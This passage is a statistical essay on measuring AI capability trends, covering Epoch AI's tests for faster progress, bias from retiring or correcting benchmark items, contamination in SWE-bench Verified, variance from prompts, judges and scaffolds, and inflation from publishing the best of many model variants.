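An analyst can avoid this trade-off by allowing larger changes in one known period, as in the Dutch labour force model during the pandemic. But the usual tests are valid only if the analyst chose the period without looking at the scores. In a rotating benchmark, the analyst can also check each batch's score separately, because a real jump should raise all of them.

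### Epoch AI's test for faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests whether the pace of progress changed on the Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The analysis starts with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and keeps only the 17 that had the highest index value so far when they were released.

Epoch AI compared a single straight line with two line segments that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted both segments by least squares for each, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error. It then resampled the data and repeated the fit to get intervals.

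| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Index points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Index points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two segments always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the models using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Adding the second segment lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6, an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break, and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 points, the two-segment model had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80%.

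This is decent evidence of a change of pace, but weaker than the ratio of 13.5 suggests. AIC penalizes extra parameters too little with so few points, and the standard small-sample correction reduces the ratio to about 4. The penalty also treats the break date as one ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of dates gives more chances to fit noise.

The treatment of measurement error matters more. The bootstrap changes which models are in the data but treats each model's index value as exact. The first four of the 17 models, all from before April 2022, have intervals 18 to 33 index points wide. They have few benchmark results, and a mistake about the difficulty of the older benchmarks could shift all four in the same direction. With the break held in April 2024, lowering all four published values by 5 points and refitting raises the earlier slope from 8.3 to 10.5 and reduces the ratio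 to about 1.45. Lowering them by 10 points reduces the ratio to about 1.2. Overestimates are plausible because, for three of the four models, the interval extends much further below the estimate than above it.

Epoch AI advises caution with values from before 2023, and reports that leaving out the models from that period does not substantially change its conclusions. Without those models, the earlier trend depends on even fewer leading models, including GPT-4, which has a value of 126 and an interval from 115 to 133. A better test would draw plausible index values for all models at once, pick out the leaders again and refit both trends. It would need an index whose errors include the covariance between models tested on the same items.

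The break date seems too early for one popular explanation, that reasoning models caused the faster trend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, looks for the cause of a similar change around February or March 2024. OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first model with built-in step-by-step reasoning, until September, and several models without such reasoning already lie on the faster trend. The fitting method may explain part of the mismatch. Two segments that have to meet cannot represent a jump in level, so if capability jumped in September, the best continuous fit might steepen some months earlier, as a smoothed estimate would.

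A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allows for a jump. It fits eight trend shapes to four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Each shape is fitted to the early data and used to predict the later scores, then refitted with one more observation, and so on. The analysis compares the shapes mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

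On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's strict limits on attempts and tools may also explain the lack of acceleration.

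Predicting later scores is a harder test than fitting old ones and makes the case for acceleration more convincing, but it still doesn't separate trend from measurement error. Epoch AI uses unweighted least squares, so a very uncertain value counts as much as a precise one. The same later model also appears in the test data for several forecasts, so there are fewer independent tests than there seem to be.

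Agreement between the measures may not be independent evidence of a speed-up either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the choice of benchmarks depends heavily on the models of the time, so the speed-up in both the Capabilities Index and METR's horizons could be a shared measurement artefact. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that show acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. Progress may really have sped up in those fields but not elsewhere.

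### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Epoch AI could not estimate a precise growth rate, because several accelerating curves predicted about equally well on each measure. Moss had the same difficulty fitting four trend shapes to METR's data. This is because small differences in curvature grow quickly outside the period with data.

Suppose a benchmark has twelve evenly spaced releases over four years, and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. A straight line and a gently accelerating curve are both candidates for the trend. The curve is 1 point above the line at both ends of the series and half a point below it in the middle. This curvature is only about half the standard error of its estimate, so the scores cannot show which shape is right. But the curve is 5.5 points above the line two years after the last score, and 13 points above it after four.

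Knowing the item covariances would give the correct standard error for the curvature, but would not make that error small. An interval calculated for a single trend shape leaves out the uncertainty about curvature. Ho and colleagues' interval for the yearly gain of leading models becomes 1.35 to 2.0 capability units over three years, but only if progress stays linear. They call their extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

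A forecaster can fit several curve shapes, weight each by how well it predicted scores left out of the fit, and report the combined range. This assumes that at least one shape is close to the true trend, and that shapes that predicted well over six months will also predict well over several years. Only data from the longer period can test the second assumption, so a forecast far beyond the length of the series depends mainly on the forecaster's reasons for expecting a particular shape.

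## When items and releases are not a fair sample

The shared-item covariance accounts for errors that average zero. But maintainers often retire items because models solve them, developers publish models because they scored well, and items can become easier the longer they are in use. Each of these shifts scores in one direction, so an analyst can calculate the covariance correctly and still get a narrow interval around the wrong trend.

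### Retiring the items that models solve

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 200 items. The maintainers retire 60 items that it always solves and add 60 that it solves 30% of the time. The model loses 60 correct answers and gains 18, so its expected score falls to 59% even though the model has not changed.

The two releases share 140 items. With an item-level correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the change is 3.6 points, or 4.5 if the analyst ignores the overlap. Accounting for the overlap therefore makes the false decline look more certain, at 5.8 standard errors instead of 4.7. A successor that is 10 points better on both the retained and new items would score 69% and still seem to have declined.

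Comparing only the retained items works in this example because the model solves 100 of those 140 items both times, so its score stays at 71%. But this depends on the model always solving the retired items. Maintainers usually see only one or a few attempts, and some of those results are due to luck.

Suppose they instead retire 60 items at random from the 160 that the model solved on a single attempt. The retained items again have 100 passes and 40 failures, a score of 71.4%. In Wang's difficulty model, the same model would solve about 90% of the former passes and 40% of the former failures on a second attempt, because some of the failures were bad luck. Its score on the retained items would rise to 75.7%, a gain of 4.3 points, even though the model had not improved. To avoid this, the evaluator can run the old model again after choosing the items and use only the new results.

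An item response model can correct the comparison if the analyst still has the results for the retired items. If the maintainers' choice of which items to retire depended only on results in the data, fitting all the results jointly by maximum likelihood needs no further correction for that choice. The retained items act as anchors, and the model estimates higher difficulties for the new items, so the drop from 80% to 59% no longer looks like a loss of ability.

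The repair fails if the maintainers threw away the old results, based their choice on private runs or replaced every item at once. It also fails if they chose new items that are unusually hard for one model. For example, some item writers keep a question only if the current leading model gets it wrong. Suppose the leading model and an equally capable rival each solve half of all candidate questions. Suppose also that the leader's results correlate at 0.5 between two attempts and at 0.3 with the rival's. The leader would then solve 25% of the kept questions when retested, and the rival would solve 35%. Fitting an item response model with one difficulty per question would turn this gap into a difference in estimated ability. Including the rejected questions would correct the error, but writers rarely publish them.

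### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Maintainers have a good reason to retire easy items. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation, which they define as the point where a benchmark can't reliably distinguish the best models and their scores are close to the highest achievable. They took the gap between the first and fifth scores on each leaderboard, divided it by its standard error to get *R*, and calculated

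saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. The share was 43% for benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% for those more than five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant.

These figures probably overstate how many benchmarks have stopped being useful. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items as the effective sample size, to keep the index from depending too strongly on benchmark size. A benchmark with 400 items counts as having 20. If its first and fifth models score 92% and 88%, the index is 0.84, but using all 400 items would give 0.03. The standard error also treats the scores as independent, although the models answered the same items. The index takes the highest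 observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated even when every model does badly.

Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. Models can also saturate a private benchmark by getting better, so this result doesn't show that keeping test items private is useless against leaks.

Forty of the benchmarks had documented quality problems. They were more often saturated than the rest, but they were also almost two years older on average, so it is unclear from the study whether the quality problems contributed to the saturation.

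### Corrections that move scores in one direction

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details, such as a particular function name, that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

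OpenAI chose which tasks to audit based on models' failures, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Such an audit is good at finding tests that reject correct solutions, but it will mostly miss tests that accept wrong ones. Dropping only the tasks it finds faulty would raise most models' scores.

How faulty tasks affect a trend depends on which models solved them. In the six months before the audit, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks. If neither leading model had solved any of them, their scores on the other 418 tasks would be 89.6% and 96.8%, and the gain would be slightly larger in points and more than three times as large on the logit scale. If instead the 30 extra tasks were all faulty ones that the newer model had solved from memory, both models would score 89.6% on the other 418 and there would be no gain.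 Memory is a realistic explanation, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. This audit looked for errors in both directions, and the engineers considered overly lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

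A model can pass a broken task. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, but the leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix. An analyst therefore can't correct the score by assuming that the model failed every broken task.

Audits of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, show how much an audit's method can affect the error rate it finds. In an earlier second review of a random subsample, Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the corrected version of 12 June, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its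 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Random sampling avoided selection bias in the first estimate, but it couldn't reveal errors that the reviewers didn't notice.

In the easier tiers, 172 of 300 problems were unchanged, 123 were corrected and five were removed. The overlap factor between the two versions is 0.58 if only unchanged problems count as shared and 0.99 if corrected ones count too. Neither value would address the main problem, which is that fixing wrong answer keys mostly raises scores. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch AI's posts, scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

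Such a correction also changes the slope. If a third of the problems are impossible to get right, and correcting them makes them as hard as the rest, a weaker model's score rises from 20% to 30% and a stronger model's from 40% to 60%, so a gain of 20 points becomes 30. Connecting the versions by adding a constant 10 points would correct the weaker model's score but leave the stronger model's 10 points too low. Multiplying all the old scores by 1.5 would work in this example, but only if faults were equally common among easy and hard problems.

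### Items that become easier with age

Benchmark items can also become easier because later models were trained on them. To check for this in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, varying its prompts to draw out memorized details. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini gave details of both the description and the fix when given only the task's identification number.

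These results establish exposure. OpenAI also found evidence that models with knowledge from this exposure were more likely to succeed, because that knowledge supplied information missing from the task description. The audit does not estimate how many points exposure adds to scores overall.

The effect on a trend depends on how the maintainers rotate items. Suppose every item becomes 4 points easier for the latest models with each release it stays in the benchmark. The table shows how many points this adds to the overall score:

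| Items in each new release | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Half permanent, half new | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A third replaced, oldest first | 0 | 2.7 | 4 | 4 |

Leaks make the trend 4 points per release too steep when the item set is fixed, even though reusing identical items minimizes the slope's sampling error. If a third of the items are replaced at each release, the score settles at 4 points too high and the slope is no longer biased. Rotation can therefore be worth the extra sampling error if leaks are serious.

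Population surveys have a similar problem called rotation group bias, in which answers differ systematically with how long people have been in the sample. The Dutch labour force survey interviewed households five times, three months apart. Estimates of the number of unemployed people based on the later interviews were tens of thousands lower than those based on the first. Van den Brakel and Krieg attribute this to several causes, including people dropping out, shorter questionnaires and a switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews.

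Statistics Netherlands used to correct for the bias with a ratio calculated from the previous three years. Van den Brakel and Krieg's model showed that the bias had grown while unemployment was falling, so a constant ratio was unlikely to be right. They instead gave each interview group its own bias that could change over time:

*y*ⱼₜ = *μ*ₜ + *λ*ⱼₜ + *δ*ⱼₜ*β*ⱼ + *e*ⱼₜ

Here *y*ⱼₜ is the estimate at time *t* from households giving their *j*th interview, *μ*ₜ is the true number of unemployed people, *λ*ⱼₜ is the group's bias and *e*ⱼₜ is its sampling error. The term *δ*ⱼₜ*β*ⱼ accounts for changes in the survey's design. Van den Brakel and Krieg set *λ* to zero for the first interview and model it as a random walk for the second to fifth.

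Setting the first interview's bias to zero is an assumption, because we can't measure absolute bias from the survey alone, just as we can't tell from scores on a fixed item set whether the set is easy. The first interview may itself be biased, since only about 55% of households responded.

In a benchmark, *j* would be the number of releases in which a batch of items has been used, and fresh items would be the reference group with *λ* = 0. The relevant age is the time between an item's publication and the end of a model's training data, so the same batch can be fresh for one model and old for another. Fresh items also need to be new to the public, because a newly added coding task may come from a repository that models have already seen. Newly written items may also contain more errors because fewer people have checked them.

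Even with fresh items as the reference, changes in difficulty between batches can hide the effect of item age. A true gain of 3 points per release produces certain expected scores. The expected scores would be the same if the true gain were 1 point, existing items became 2 points easier with each release, and each new batch were 2 points easier than the last. No series of batch scores, however long, can separate these two explanations. A model trained before either of two batches appeared can help. Leaks can't explain the difference between its scores on them, so that difference estimates how much the batches differ in difficulty, apart from run noise and any tendency for one batch to suit that model.

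### Running the old and new designs in parallel

The Dutch survey changed in 2010, when telephone interviews replaced many of the face-to-face first interviews. Van den Brakel and Krieg used the *δ* and *β* terms to model the resulting jumps in level. For each group, *δ* is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and *β* is the size of the jump. They assumed the change affected only the level of the series, but similar terms could represent a change in slope.

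Statistics Netherlands ran the old and new designs in parallel for six months, with about 19,000 households answering under the old design and 17,000 under the new one. The new design raised the estimated number of unemployed people by an average of 55,000, with a standard error of 17,000. The monthly differences ranged from 1,000 to 110,000, so an estimate from a single month would have been unreliable. The budget covered parallel first interviews only, so Statistics Netherlands had to use the model to estimate the breaks in the other four groups.

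The figures below are averages for the last 12 months of the series. They show how the treatment of the break in the first group affected the estimated trend, with standard errors in brackets:

| Treatment of the break | Estimated break | Trend in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the series alone | 36,000 (12,000) | 452,000 (18,000) |
| Parallel run used as a prior estimate | 43,000 (10,000) | 445,000 (16,000) |
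| Fixed at the parallel-run average | 55,000 (17,000) | 435,000 (13,000) |

The last method has the smallest standard error for the trend only because it treats the 55,000 as exact. Including the uncertainty in that figure would raise the trend's standard error to roughly 20,000.

The usual checks of one-step prediction errors couldn't show which treatment was best. A larger break lowers the estimated trend by nearly the same amount, so all the treatments predict new survey results about equally well. Van den Brakel and Krieg also found that the flexible bias terms absorbed part of the break. When they held the bias constant, the estimated break rose by about 7,000 in the treatments that did not fix it in advance.

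They chose a version of the fixed method that used the actual difference for each month of the parallel run. It gave the smoothest transition, and of the four versions that used no outside data, it was the only one in which unemployment continued to fall, as labour market experts expected. This choice was sensible for an official series that had to continue without a visible jump. Choosing a benchmark correction this way would be risky, because a forecaster who expects steady progress could pick the correction that produces it.

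Benchmark maintainers can run a parallel test by scoring old models on both the old and new item sets. Unlike survey agencies, they can repeat the old measurement years later if the model is still available. Suppose each version has 200 items, models scoring near 50% answer every item once, and the item sets affect all models equally. Under Wang's difficulty model, the estimated break then has a standard error from run noise of 3.5 points with one old model and 1.1 points with ten.

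The models should cover a wide range of ability, because corrections like those to FrontierMath change the scores of strong and weak models by different amounts. The maintainers should change one part of the evaluation at a time where they can. The Dutch estimate of 55,000 combines the effects of every change in the redesign, whereas METR could separate the effect of its new software from that of its new tasks by running models in both systems.

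### Prompts, judges and scaffolds

A score also depends on the wording of the prompt, on any AI model that judges the answers, and on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through several steps. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

item variance / *N* + prompt variance / *V* + judge variance / *M* + interactions

for *N* items, *V* prompts and *M* judges. As *N* grows, the prompt and judge terms stay the same.

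*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Messing had three AI judges mark these comparisons with five prompts each and used the average as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but contained the average only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around one judge's estimates.

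The main source of this error varies by benchmark. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between items were the main source, and four suitable prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. But a fifth prompt didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many of their responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded that prompt because it changed the task.

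Messing compared 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A scaffold's effect on one model relative to the others had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, which include only variation between reruns, separated four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, but intervals that also included variation between tasks and scaffolds separated none.

If all models in a series use the same scaffold, any advantage it gives them equally cancels in the trend, but an advantage specific to one model does not. For a score near 50% on 500 items, adding 3.5 points of scaffold variation to the sampling error raises the standard error from 2.2 to 4.2 points. With 5,000 items, the combined standard error would still be 3.6 points. This extra error matters only if the question extends to scaffolds other than the one tested.

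Changing the procedure partway through a series can bias the slope. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) because more models were reaching the limit. Epoch AI then re-ran a selection of recent, high-performing models. In a series that mixes the two protocols, any gain from the higher limit appears only at the recent end. Older models might have gained less, but that is a guess without re-running some of them.

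In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected the statement of one Tier 4 problem and retested it only on models that had scored above 10% on the tier. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The bias should be small, because one problem out of 48 is worth about 2 percentage points and the weaker models probably would have failed anyway. But it favors the models that were already ahead, since only they got another chance. Retesting a random sample of the weaker models would have been an easy check.

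Technical failures can lower scores too. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, network errors or timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems, and most of these counted as wrong answers. The published score was 2%. Running the test again would fix this error, but adding more problems over the same connection would not.

### Selecting the models with the best scores

Many capability trends, including Epoch AI's test for faster progress, use only models that set a record when they were released. A model is more likely to set a record if its error is positive, so the errors in such a series don't average zero.

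The table shows how far, on average, the record would exceed the true value if every model had the same capability, near 50%. Each model answers 200 items once, and *r* is 0.5 when models share items.

| Models tested so far | Separate items | Same items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 4.7 |

The record rises quickly and then more slowly, although nothing has improved. If each new model is better than the last by much more than the noise, nearly every model sets a record, so the selection has little effect. The bias is therefore worst when progress is slow or when many similar models appear close together. As with Epoch AI's test, the remedy is to estimate all the models' capabilities, with their errors, before picking out the leaders.

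Developers can make a similar selection before anyone else sees the scores. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published the best, according to research cited by Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* If *K* variants have the same true capability, the expected inflation is

*E*(largest of *K* standard normal values) × *σ* × √(1 − *ρ*)

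where *σ* is the standard error of one score and *ρ* is the correlation between the variants' score errors. For 27 variants, the first factor is about 2.0. On 200 items with scores near 50%, the published score would be about 7 points too high if the errors were independent, 5.2 if *ρ* were 0.46 and 2.2 if it were 0.90.

If a developer selects from the same number of variants at every release, and the other factors stay the same, the trend's level is too high but its slope is not biased. If the number grows from one to 27 over five releases, with *ρ* = 0.46, the 5.2 points of inflation at the last release look like progress. Some of the chosen variant's advantage may be real if the variants differ in capability, and that part should stay in the trend.

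Yang and Chen measured *ρ* in five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on MMLU and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Pooling all the items gave a typical correlation of 0.90, but the correlation was 0.46 for the leaderboard score, which weights the two benchmarks equally. GSM8K had 8.6% of the items but contributed 91% of that score's sampling variance, and the versions' results on it were much less correlated. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Weighting also affects the item-level correlation *r* in the overlap formula whenever a score is an average of categories, as on LiveBench.

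The number of hidden variants is usually unknown, so Yang and Chen calculate how many a published lead could withstand for a given minimum correlation. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even before correcting for hidden variants, so ordinary noise was the larger problem on this leaderboard.

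Yang and Chen's method no longer supported two of the other three leads after allowing for 27 variants with correlations of at least 0.56. The third lead didn't meet the method's assumptions, but a more cautious correction that assumes nothing about the correlation still supported it. The top-ranked model's lead could withstand 27 variants only if their correlations were all at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for other estimated quantities, a condition nobody outside the developer could check.

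More data reduces the part of the inflation that comes from sampling. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena by choosing the best of 27 variants. With about 3,500 votes per model, the gain would be 10 Elo points if people vote, but 41 if one AI judge with one prompt replaces them, because more data doesn't remove errors from the judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the 41-point gain to 7.

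The simplest remedy for either kind of selection is to test the chosen model again on items that were not used to choose it. Item luck and run noise in the first test cannot inflate the new score. Developers could also publish the number of variants they tested and the results for all of them, so that analysts could account for the selection directly. Yang and Chen add that a declared number is weak evidence without a record that the developer fixed the list of variants before seeing any benchmark results.
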